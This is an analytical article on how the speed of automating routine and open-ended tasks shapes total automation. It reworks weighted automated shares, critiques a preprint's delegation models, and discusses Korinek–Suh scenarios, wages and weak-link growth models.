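# How the speed of automating routine and open-ended tasks shapes total automation

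## Routine tasks, open-ended tasks and how an automated share is counted

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. Cash machines count out banknotes, which bank tellers used to do, but tellers still sort out disputed payments and sell loans. Economists who study automation therefore usually look at tasks instead of whole jobs, and ask what fraction of the work machines do. That fraction depends on the mix of routine tasks, which follow known steps, and open-ended tasks, which have a goal or method that somebody has to work out along the way. Machines took over much of the routine work decades ago, and with artificial intelligence (AI) they have now started to do open-ended work too.

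### Why economists divide jobs into tasks

In the standard economic model of production, labour and machinery are separate inputs with fixed roles. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, objected that the division of work between them keeps changing. An airport check-in machine prints boarding passes in place of a gate agent, and the same technology helps that agent find a stranded passenger another flight. The technology replaces the worker in one task and assists in another, which is hard to represent in a model with only labour and capital. Autor defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction matters because workers with the same skills can move to different tasks when technology changes.

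The usual definition of routine work comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples include calculation, record-keeping, watching the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as computer code. Nonroutine tasks include medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others, truck driving and cleaning.

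Whether a task counts as routine does not depend on its prestige or the schooling it requires. Driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque both counted as nonroutine in 2003, though most adults do them easily. Routine tasks are also easy to confuse with repetitive ones, as Autor found when he and a colleague asked American households in a 2008 survey how much of the day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners, guards and food-service workers reported about as much as clerical workers did, and transport workers reported more. Mopping a floor is repetitive, but it is hard to automate because a machine would have to see and adapt to what is around it.

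The 2003 definition refers to programmed rules, which is a bigger weakness now than it was then. Autor and colleagues noted that software that learns patterns had so far played little role in the computer revolution. But a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text and code, learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Stretching "routine" to cover whatever machines can currently do would fix the definition, but it would also make the claim "machines automate routine work first" true by definition.

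It is safer to define both terms by the task. A routine task is one that a person or machine can do by following explicit steps towards a known result. An open-ended task is one whose goal, method or standard of success nobody has fully specified in advance. "Open-ended" is slightly broader than "nonroutine", which concerned only the method. A drive across town has a fixed goal and an open method, while a wedding speech has an open goal, method and standard of success. A task can also change class. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's remark that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. For example, painting guide lines on a warehouse floor turns some open-ended driving into routine driving.

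### Four things that "complex" can mean

People often describe AI as good at simple tasks and poor at complex ones. "Complex" can refer to any of four properties, each of which occurs without the others in some everyday tasks.

| Property | Meaning | A task that has it without the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Long | A person needs many hours | Addressing two thousand envelopes from a printed list |
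| Difficult | Few people can do it, or most attempts fail | Solving a hard two-move chess puzzle in a newspaper |
| Messy | Goals are unclear, conditions change, or mistakes are permanent | Carrying a full tray of drinks through a crowd |
| Hard to verify | Nobody can tell cheaply and reliably whether the result is good | Washing one's hands before cooking |

Routine tasks, such as hand-washing and stuffing envelopes, can be long or hard to verify. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes similar distinctions among the task characteristics that matter when delegating to an AI system. It separates complexity, in the narrow sense of difficulty, from duration, uncertainty, reversibility and verifiability. A mathematical proof may be very difficult but still be checked automatically, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

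Length is the easiest of the four properties to measure, since it only requires timing a competent person. The best-known measure of AI progress uses it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They defined an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time those people need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Their organisation, the research non-profit METR, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone.

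The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI better in some cases than in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole set. But difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was a much smaller step for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. They also cite earlier work on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, where human time predicted AI success poorly.

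*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives part of the reason. AI systems can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time, so human time alone cannot explain everything they can do. These properties are also hard to separate in any real set of tasks. A research note by METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, because its roughly 230 tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as in length. If the long tasks in a set are also the messy ones, messiness may partly explain why success falls with length.

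A small trial shows that these properties do not always occur together in office work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member of that research organisation gave AI agents (systems that operate software on their own) three of his work tasks: moving a finished article from a word processor to two websites, writing an article, and rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model. Moving the article takes him two tedious hours and needs no expertise, yet in February 2026 one agent struggled even to copy the text, and another copied it but invented the footnotes. The task was also messy, since at one point the cursor hovered over a button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. He found writing an article easier than rebuilding the website, but he expected AI to master the website sooner. Part of his reason was verifiability,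 because nobody can say exactly what makes an article good, so developers have trouble measuring improvement and training towards it. This is one person's judgement after 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and newer agents have since replaced the ones he used, so the trial is better evidence for treating the properties separately than for what AI can do today.

### Capability, use and delegation

Companies don't always automate a task that a machine can do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used many industrial robots to build cars in Japan but few in India. The robots were presumably no worse in India, but wages there were about a tenth of the Japanese level.

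People may use a machine for a task yet be far from delegating it. Delegation means that the machine does the work, while a person only sets the goal or checks the result. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who writes reports faster with a language model's help, although a licensed doctor still has to read the images and sign. The paper contrasts this with checking a bank statement against a ledger. A model that could only converse saved little time on that task, but an agent with access to both systems can complete all of it.

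The limits on delegation may have little to do with ability. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which is more than splitting a job into pieces, and an employer may keep a task with a person simply because somebody must answer for the outcome. Delegation is also not always a subset of use, or use a subset of capability, because people can give a machine work that it does badly. If the result is hard to verify, they may keep doing so for a long time, and a record of what people delegate would then overstate what the machine can do. "AI does 30% of this work" can therefore mean three different things, depending on whether the 30% comes from tests of ability, records of use or records of delegated tasks.

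### Adding up the total

Whichever of the three a study measures, the total is a weighted average:

automated share = sum over task types of (weight of the type × share automated within the type)

The weights add up to one and can represent each group's share of the tasks, the working time or the cost. The choice among these can affect the automated share more than any property of the machines does. Suppose a job has ten tasks and a 40-hour week. Six tasks are routine and together take 12 hours, or 30% of the week, while the four open-ended tasks take the other 28 hours. If machines take over only the six routine tasks, the automated share is 60% by count (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) and 30% by time (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0). By cost it may be smaller still. If the machines do their 12 hours of work for the price of one hour of the worker's pay, they account for 1/29, or about 3%, of what the employer now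 spends.

Counting tasks is the weakest of these methods, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If a machine files the letters, splitting that task into sorting, labelling and shelving adds two automated tasks to the count without adding any work. Measuring time is more reliable, but people spend no time on a task once a machine does it, so the sensible measure is the hours a person would have needed.

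The total automated share can also change without machines taking on any new kinds of task. If the worker spends the 12 freed hours on more of the open-ended tasks, the job contains 12 hours' worth of machine work and 40 hours of human work. The automated share falls from 30% to 23% (12/52), even though the machines do as much as before. If the employer instead orders three times as much routine work because it has become so cheap, and leaves the rest of the job unchanged, the share rises to 56% (36/64). Autor describes this second pattern as the historical one for computing, with the use of routine information-processing growing enormously as its cost fell.

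When shares and weights both change, a standard formula separates them:

change in total = sum of (average weight × change in share) + sum of (average share × change in weight)

Averaging the values at the start and end dates makes the split exact. Autor and colleagues used the same arithmetic to divide shifts in the American task mix into changes within industries and movements of workers between industries. If machines go from doing half of routine work to all of it, and from none of open-ended work to a tenth, while routine work shrinks from 30% to 25% of hours, the total automated share rises from 15% to 32.5%. Greater automation within the two types of work adds 21 percentage points, and the shift of hours towards open-ended work subtracts 3.5.

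Weights make a large difference in real data too. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, on a four-level scale of how far an AI agent could take over the task. With every description counted once, 50.0% were at least partly delegable. The figure fell to 38.6% when they weighted occupations by worldwide employment and counted tasks within an occupation equally, and to 35.2% when they also weighted those tasks by importance and frequency. Most of the drop comes from the employment weights, because much of the world's employment is in farming, crafts and other physical jobs that software cannot do. Only 2.5% was fully delegable. The two researchers call the weighted result a share of "task time", but frequency measures how often a task comes up, not how long it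 takes, so a daily five-minute task gets the same weight as an equally important daily three-hour one.

Fixed weights also go out of date. Autor and colleagues compare official descriptions of a secretary's job from 1976 and 2000. The first covers typing, shorthand and dealing with callers, while the second describes many secretaries as training new staff and doing research on the internet. A study that held the 1976 task list fixed would have recorded the automation of typing but not the work that replaced it.

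### Level of ability and rate of improvement

The share of a task type that is automated depends on how well machines can do it now, while forecasts depend on how fast they are improving, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizons for visual computer use (work done by looking at a screen and clicking) were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. Both were doubling roughly twice a year. Machines could therefore have a five-hour horizon on the headline tasks and a three-minute horizon on visual computer use at the same time.

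A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so at two doublings a year screen work trails by about 2.7 to 3.3 years for as long as the rates stay equal. The horizon would also have to grow by a factor of 40 to get from three minutes to the two hours of the article-moving task. That would take until late 2028, and the Epoch AI writer independently gave even odds for mid-2028. Both dates are early for useful automation, because a 50% horizon means failure on half the attempts at tasks of that length.

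A field that is far behind can take years to catch up even if it improves faster. If screen work improved by three doublings a year and the headline tasks by two, the gap would shrink by one doubling a year and take another five to seven years to close. Such a field can improve rapidly while the share of its tasks that machines do stays close to zero. That share can climb quickly once the level passes what most of the tasks require, and the effect on the total depends on the field's weight in it.

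## Models of the share of tasks handed to machines

A weighted average gives the automated share at a single date. To project the share over time, a model also needs a rule for how quickly people hand over each type of task. The preprint *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues, 2025) proposes three such rules. Its numbers are illustrative, but anyone can rerun the models with other speeds to see which assumptions affect the results most.

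### Two classes of task, two speeds

One of the models divides work into routine tasks and tasks that Alpay and colleagues call complex, by which they mean open-ended and creative ones. Let x be the fraction of tasks in a class that machines do, counted by number of tasks. Each year it changes by this rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) + r · x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · (AI payoff − human payoff)

A payoff is one score that combines quality, time and cost. The sensitivity r, set at 0.2, controls how strongly people respond to the difference in payoffs. The rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how a strategy spreads through a population when it does better than the alternative. Because of the factor x(1 − x), the share x changes fastest when machines do half of the tasks, and hardly at all when they do almost none or almost all. This pattern would make sense if people mostly learn to delegate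 from others who already do.

| | Routine | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the total | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Automated share in 2025 | 30% | 5% |
| Human payoff (constant) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| AI payoff in 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Yearly gain in AI payoff | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the first year, machines are ahead by 0.2 on routine tasks, so their share grows by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0084, from 30% to 30.8%. On open-ended tasks they are behind by 0.7, and their share drops from 5% to 4.3%. By 2045, machines do 87% of routine tasks and 0.6% of open-ended ones. Their share of all tasks rises from 20% to 53%, and all of the growth comes from routine tasks.

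A continuous approximation makes the effect of speed easier to see. If the yearly steps are small, the rule becomes

dx/dt = r · x(1 − x) · D(t)

where D(t) is the payoff gap at time t. Now take the log-odds of x, which is ln(x/(1 − x)). Its rate of change is dx/dt divided by x(1 − x), so the awkward factor cancels and the log-odds simply grow at the rate r · D(t). If the gap starts at D₀ and widens by s each year, then after t years

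log-odds(t) = log-odds(0) + r · (D₀t + st²/2)

For routine tasks, the accumulated gap over 20 years is 0.2 × 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 14. Multiplying this by 0.2 adds 2.8 to the log-odds, raising them from −0.85 to 1.95. This gives a share of 88%, compared with 87% when the model runs year by year.

The formula also shows that the effect of the starting gap grows in proportion to time, while the effect of speed grows in proportion to time squared, so speed matters little at first and a lot later. The next table varies only the yearly gain on open-ended tasks.

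| Yearly gain on open-ended tasks | Payoffs cross | Total in 2045 | Total in 2060 | Machines do half of open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (published) | 2060 | 53% | 60% | about 2112 |
| 0.05 | 2039 | 53% | 66% | about 2067 |
| 0.10 | 2032 | 59% | 99% | about 2050 |

These totals come from the continuous formula. Run year by year, the model gives 57% instead of 59%, and 64% instead of 66%.

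At the published speed, the total share of automated tasks levels off near 60% because routine tasks have a weight of 0.6. By 2060 machines do nearly all of the routine work and almost none of the open-ended work, and the total is still only about 62% in 2095. On a chart of those decades, the division of labour between people and machines would look permanent.

The starting gap causes the delay. Machines begin 0.7 behind on open-ended tasks, so with a yearly gain of s they need 0.7/s years to catch up, and their share keeps shrinking until they do. The share then takes equally long to return to its initial 5%. At a gain of 0.05, it falls for 14 years and recovers for another 14, reaching 5% again only in 2053. Raising the speed from 0.02 to 0.05 therefore makes almost no difference to the total in 2045, and someone who tracked only the total until then could not tell which speed was the true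 one.

Doubling the gain on routine tasks to 0.10 raises total automation in 2045 to 59%, as does making progress on open-ended tasks five times faster. But routine tasks can contribute at most 60 percentage points, so automating them faster adds almost nothing by 2060.

### Whether people keep a share for good

In the two-speed model, the AI payoff on open-ended tasks rises every year while the human payoff stays constant, so the AI payoff overtakes the human one in 2060, 15 years after the simulation stops. From then on, the automated share of open-ended tasks climbs towards 100%, even at the published speed. The model therefore doesn't support Alpay and colleagues' conclusion that the long-run outcome is a stable partnership in which people keep a substantial part of the work.

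The level of the plateau is also an assumption. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect a general view that most jobs contain more routine work than complex work. If the weights were swapped, the total would level off near 40%. The payoffs have no units and aren't based on data. The preprint offers the model as a benchmark, which is a reasonable use, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

The simulation also breaks a rule in Alpay and colleagues' theory, that a task handed to machines never returns to people. The automated share of open-ended tasks falls from 5% in 2025 to 0.6%, so people take back almost nine in ten of the open-ended tasks that machines did. This happens because the simulation gives every open-ended task the same payoff. In reality, the first 5% would presumably be the tasks that machines do best, and people would have no reason to take those back. If the share stays at 5% until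 the payoffs cross, as the rule requires, total automation reaches 73% in 2060 instead of 66% with a yearly gain of 0.05.

The mathematical argument for a stable partnership concerns fixed points, which are divisions of tasks that the handover rule leaves unchanged. Alpay and colleagues prove that at least one fixed point exists, but their proof doesn't show how much work people keep. If machines are at least as good as people at every task, the rule assigns every task to machines, so full automation is also a fixed point.

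They also claim that the process gets there in a finite number of steps, because infinitely many positive additions would exceed a total of 1. But 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1.

Alpay and colleagues' argument that there is only one fixed point also fails. Let g(x) be next year's automated share if this year's is x. They assume that g is strictly increasing, so a larger share this year always leads to a larger share next year, and infer that g(x) = x has at most one solution. But g(x) = 3x² − 2x³ is strictly increasing between 0 and 1 and has three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1. They suppose that two fixed points would contradict the assumption, but each fixed point maps to itself, so the larger one stays larger, as the assumption requires. The argument would work if any difference between two shares shrank by at least a constant factor every year. They mention this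 stronger condition but don't show that delegation satisfies it. This matters because, with several fixed points, where an economy ends up depends on where it starts. In the example above, a share that starts slightly below 1/2 falls toward 0, and one that starts slightly above 1/2 rises toward 1.

### A boundary that moves through the tasks

Two classes are a crude description of work, and another model in the preprint replaces them with a scale of complexity θ from 0 to 1. The human payoff is 1 + 1.5θ. The AI payoff is 1.3704 − 2.5θ + 0.04336t, where t is the number of years since 2025. Machines do a task when their payoff is at least as high as the human one. Setting the two equal gives the automation boundary, the complexity below which machines do the work:

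θ(t) = (0.3704 + 0.04336t) / 4

The boundary starts at 0.093 and moves up by 0.0108 a year. The automated share depends on how many tasks lie below it. Alpay and colleagues assume that task complexity follows a Beta(2, 5) distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.2 and has a long tail of harder tasks. The automated share, which is the area under the curve to the left of the boundary, is 10% in 2025, 35% in 2035 and 60% in 2045.

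The first and last of those figures are inputs, because Alpay and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the model would give about 10% in 2025 and 60% in 2045, partly to match their other results. The model determines the shape of the path between them. The boundary moves at a constant speed, but the share grows by 2.0 percentage points a year in 2025, 2.7 in 2035, when the boundary passes the peak of the curve, and 1.2 in 2060. The pace of automation can therefore rise and fall without any change in the pace of technical progress, depending on how many tasks lie near the boundary.

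Machines also end up doing every task in this model. Progress is linear and task complexity has a maximum of 1, so the automation boundary reaches the hardest task after (4 − 0.3704)/0.04336 ≈ 84 years. Machines do 86% of tasks in 2060, 99% by about 2082 and all of them around 2109.

Alpay and colleagues also vary the speed of progress and the mix of tasks. A larger p, the first parameter of the Beta distribution, means more complex work.

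| Automated share in 2045 | Yearly AI gain 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 (mostly simple tasks) | 50.5% | 71.6% | 85.6% |
| p = 2.0 | 44.8% | 66.7% | 82.7% |
| p = 3.0 | 39.8% | 62.2% | 80.4% |
| p = 3.5 (more complex tasks) | 38.7% | 61.5% | 80.5% |

Speed seems to matter far more than the mix of tasks. Raising the speed from 0.03 to 0.07 adds 35 to 42 points, while moving from the simplest mix to the most complex subtracts at most 12. However, part of this difference comes from how the table was built. The figures for p = 3 fit the formula only if the starting boundary shifts so that machines still do 10% of tasks in 2025. If the AI payoff keeps its published starting level, machines do 2% of the tasks in that mix in 2025 and, at the slowest speed, 23% in 2045 instead of 40%. Resetting the start makes sense if the 10% was observed, but it hides most of the effect of harder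 work.

The model also gives machines the same yearly gain on every task, so it can't show what happens when they improve faster on simple work. A small change makes this possible. Suppose the yearly gain is 0.04336 × (1 − θ), so that it shrinks to nothing at the hardest task. The boundary becomes

θ(t) = (0.3704 + 0.04336t) / (4 + 0.04336t)

which gets ever closer to 1 without arriving. The automated share is then 48% in 2045 and 67% in 2060, compared with 60% and 86% when progress is even. Some human work remains at every date, though after a century it's down to about 6%.

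### New human tasks as a counterweight

Only the third model in the preprint has a human share that lasts. It treats automation as a flow in two directions:

dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx

Each year machines take over a fraction α of the tasks that people still do, while new human tasks appear in proportion β to the work that machines do. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, at

x* = α / (α + β)

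Alpay and colleagues set α at 0.10 and β at 0.05, which gives a long-run share of two-thirds. They describe these values as an illustration, not as estimates.

The three models start from similar places and give similar results for 2045, but they differ a great deal before and after it.

| Automated share | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds | 20% | 23% | 53% | 100% |
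| Moving boundary | 10% | 22% | 60% | 100% |
| Flow with new tasks | 10% | 42% | 65% | 67% |

The lasting human share in the flow model follows from the assumption that β stays above zero. With β = 0, machines end up doing every task, and with β = 0.10 they do half. Alpay and colleagues also attribute the human third to tasks that are extremely hard to automate, but the equation includes no such tasks, since α is the same for every remaining task.

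More concretely, β can be read as the growth rate of the number of tasks in the economy. If that number grows by 5% a year and people do all the new tasks at first, the automated share follows exactly this equation with β = 0.05. People then do each task for an average of 1/α, or ten years, before a machine takes it over. They keep a third of the work only because machines are slow to learn new tasks. If machines could do half of the new tasks from the day they appeared, the long-run automated share would be 83%. If they could do all of them, it would be 100%.

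Earlier waves of automation created new kinds of work, which gives some support for a positive β. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes this effect in three scenarios for 2030. It first multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the fraction of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks, and it weights tasks by the wages paid for them before AI. It then assumes that AI does part of this work on its own and helps a worker with the rest, and that each automated task leads to a certain number of new tasks for people.

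| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of it that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net loss of human tasks | 1% | 7% | 27% |

The last row is the product of the rows above it, after subtracting the new tasks. New tasks halve the loss in the modest scenario but do nothing in the extreme one, where reducing the loss would matter most. The researchers chose this pattern, and only the ratio of 0.5 comes from an estimate, in earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

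A ratio below one also can't preserve human work indefinitely if machines can eventually learn the new tasks. If each automated task creates half a new one, which creates a quarter when a machine takes it over, and so on, the series adds up to two. Human work therefore runs out once machines have taken over twice the original amount. This problem doesn't arise in Korinek and colleagues' model, which ends in 2030, or in the flow model, which assumes that machine work keeps generating new human tasks every year even without further automation.

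Their starting point also differs from the preprint's. For mid-2026, they put the share of tasks affected at 14% and use at 10%, which multiply to 1.4% of work done with AI. Alpay and colleagues start the flow model at 10% a year earlier and justify that figure with studies of how many tasks language models *could* affect. Those studies measure ability or potential, not how much work is delegated to the models.

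Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that new tasks will always need people. They break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the entries in O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. In their view, innovation only recombines such pieces. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) was a new occupation, but it consisted of things people already did: deciding what they want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If a machine can already do the pieces, a new combination gives people no lasting protection from automation. Korinek and Suh assume that new work is made of existing pieces, but do not test this. Their argument would fail if machines could do the pieces but not fit them together,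 although they count planning among the pieces.

### The distribution of complexity

Korinek and Suh also use a moving boundary, but they define a task's complexity as the amount of computation a machine needs to do it, which is different from the task's length, difficulty, messiness or verifiability. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes a machine far more computation than adding up a column of numbers, though people find walking easier. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that grows exponentially, as computing power has for decades.

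How automation proceeds depends on how many tasks lie far above the threshold. Korinek and Suh represent the case where human tasks can be arbitrarily complex with a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of tasks more complex than I is I^(−λ). A small λ means a thick tail, with many very complex tasks. If the threshold grows at a rate g, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks at the rate λg and never reaches zero.

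In the other case, task complexity has a maximum, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. The threshold eventually passes this maximum, and machines can then do every task, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same speed of technical progress can therefore leave humans with some work permanently or eventually with none.

Korinek and Suh simulate both cases from the same starting point, with machines doing 61% of tasks. This is much higher than the starting shares in the other models because it covers everything that capital does, including work that people handed over to machines generations ago. They chose the value so that workers receive 66% of income, rather than by counting tasks.

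- In the "business as usual" scenario, complexity is unbounded and the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year. Machines do 68% of tasks after 20 years and 86% after a century.
- The two AGI scenarios have bounded complexity, and the human share falls to zero in a straight line. It takes 20 years in one (about 2 percentage points a year) and 5 years in the other (almost 8). Both periods come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.
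- In the fourth scenario AI takes over a large block of tasks within a few years, but an unbounded tail remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

In the unbounded case, only the product of λ and g matters, so fast progress through a thick tail has the same effect as slow progress through a thin one. Korinek and Suh accordingly write in one version of their abstract that lasting work for people depends on slow automation, and in another that it depends on a thick tail.

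Nobody has measured the distribution, and past automation can't reveal much about its upper end. The tasks that machines already do all lie below the threshold, so they don't show how many tasks lie far above it or whether the distribution has a maximum. This is the weakest part of the model because the long-run result depends on the upper end.

The choice of distribution also separates optimists about AI from sceptics. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) contrasts Korinek's range of complexity with Acemoglu's division into easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, depend on context and are difficult to check. Acemoglu expects AI to add little to hard tasks over ten years and to reach only about 5% of output.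 On a continuous scale, hard tasks are further along, so machines reach them later.

Shenk describes the two economists' growth figures as 25-fold apart by comparing a productivity gain of 0.71% over a decade with GDP growth of 18% in a single year. At 18% a year, the economy would be more than five times as large after ten years, so the real gap is far bigger. The 18% follows from the values that Korinek and Suh chose for productivity, saving and depreciation, not from a measured trend, and it applies once machines can do everything.

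In the two-speed model, if machines start far enough behind people on hard tasks, slow but steady progress on those tasks looks like a permanent limit for decades. This makes it hard to tell slow progress from a real limit using only the total share of tasks automated. A better test would track the automated share of hard tasks separately, along with how far machines are from matching people on them.

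### Automation against capital accumulation

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how much capital (machines, computers and buildings) the economy has for the tasks it can automate, so keeping a share of the tasks doesn't guarantee workers good pay. People can do any task, but capital can do only the automatable ones. The model also assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

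Suppose the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, and that one unit of either produces the same amount when assigned to a task it can do. If machines do a fraction Φ of the tasks, each of these gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. As long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. This holds when

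Φ < K / (K + L)

In the simulations, capital (K) starts at 4.6 and labour (L) at 1, so the limit is 82%, above the initial 61%. Once automation passes the limit, too few tasks that only people can do remain to occupy everyone. Some people then work alongside machines on tasks that either can do, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

Before that point, automation pushes wages up by putting plentiful capital to use on more tasks, which raises output, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, wages first rise and then fall, and the fall can be abrupt. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that substitute very poorly for each other, wages rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then fall by around 85% as automation goes from 83% to 91%.

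But capital doesn't stay fixed. Automation raises the return on investment, so people invest more, and the extra capital raises the limit. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. For an unbounded distribution, they work out which outpaces the other in the long run. With the values they use in their simulations, the outcomes are as follows.

| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Wages in the long run | Workers' share of income |
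|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Grow at twice that rate | Stays above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes | Falls towards zero |
| Above 18% | Sink to what capital earns and stop growing | Falls towards zero |

At the business-as-usual rate of 1%, wages grow by 2% a year and workers end up with 57% of income. In the middle range, Korinek and Suh's formulas give output growth of 18% a year and slower wage growth, so the workers' share must shrink to zero. Their proposition gives a limit of one instead, which must be a slip.

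The thresholds depend heavily on how much people save. Raising the model's risk-aversion parameter from 2 to 3, which makes households less willing to put off consumption, lowers the thresholds to 6% and 12%. Even then, automation would have to proceed at many times the business-as-usual rate for workers to lose out in this model.

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before full automation. In the five-year version, automation rises from 61% to the initial limit of 82% in less than three years, and wages collapse after about three. In the 20-year version, capital has more time to grow, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. Wages can also recover, so a collapse would not prove that human work was coming to an end. In the scenario with a sudden block of automation followed by a long tail, wages collapse at first because capital can't keep up, but by about the ninth year there is enough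 capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

People may also keep tasks that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, and enough of them could keep labour scarce even when full automation is possible. They also consider a government that slows automation to raise wages as fast as possible. In the 20-year AGI scenario, it would have no reason to intervene until year 14. After that, it would limit the decline in human tasks to 9% a year, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

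Korinek and Suh's extension with a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, shows most clearly that the share of tasks left to people doesn't determine their pay. They give the resource a 10% share of income and otherwise keep the business-as-usual scenario, including its endless supply of complex human tasks. Because the resource can't grow, extra capital becomes less useful and people stop adding to it, while automation continues. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour earns no more than capital, even though machines still can't do about 30% of the tasks.

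## Growth models in which the slowest tasks limit output

The share of tasks left to people determines neither how much an economy produces nor how much those people are paid. Suppose machines did nine tenths of the steps in building a house, instantly and for free. The house would still take as long as people needed for the other tenth. Economists call a necessary task a weak link if its low output limits total output, however much of the other tasks gets done. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It is the main reason some economists expect both very capable AI and slow growth.

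### Output from two tasks that need each other

Economists usually represent weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With an amount R of routine work and an amount C of open-ended work, output is

Y = [a · R^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) · C^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where a is the weight of routine work and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, both outer and inner exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

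Y = 2 / (1/R + 1/C)

With R = C = 1, output is 1. Raising R to 10 increases output to 2/1.1 = 1.82, and output approaches 2 as R grows without limit. Once R is 10, further improvement in machines' routine work adds little to output. Doubling R then raises output by about 5%, while doubling C raises it by about 83%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output if R rises tenfold | Output if R rises without limit |
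|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No ceiling |

These figures hold C fixed, which is a strong assumption. If machines do all the routine work, the people who used to do it can move to the open-ended task. If half the workforce did each task and everyone is equally good at both, this move doubles C and raises the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5 from 2 to 4.

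Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies puts the average at 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are an upper limit for σ, because they include cases where a firm hands a whole task to a machine. Jones and Tonetti also cite computers, which have become far more powerful and much cheaper. If tasks were easy to substitute, the economy would have shifted towards whatever computers do, and computers would account for a growing share of national income. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about people, who have 100 million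 times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive.

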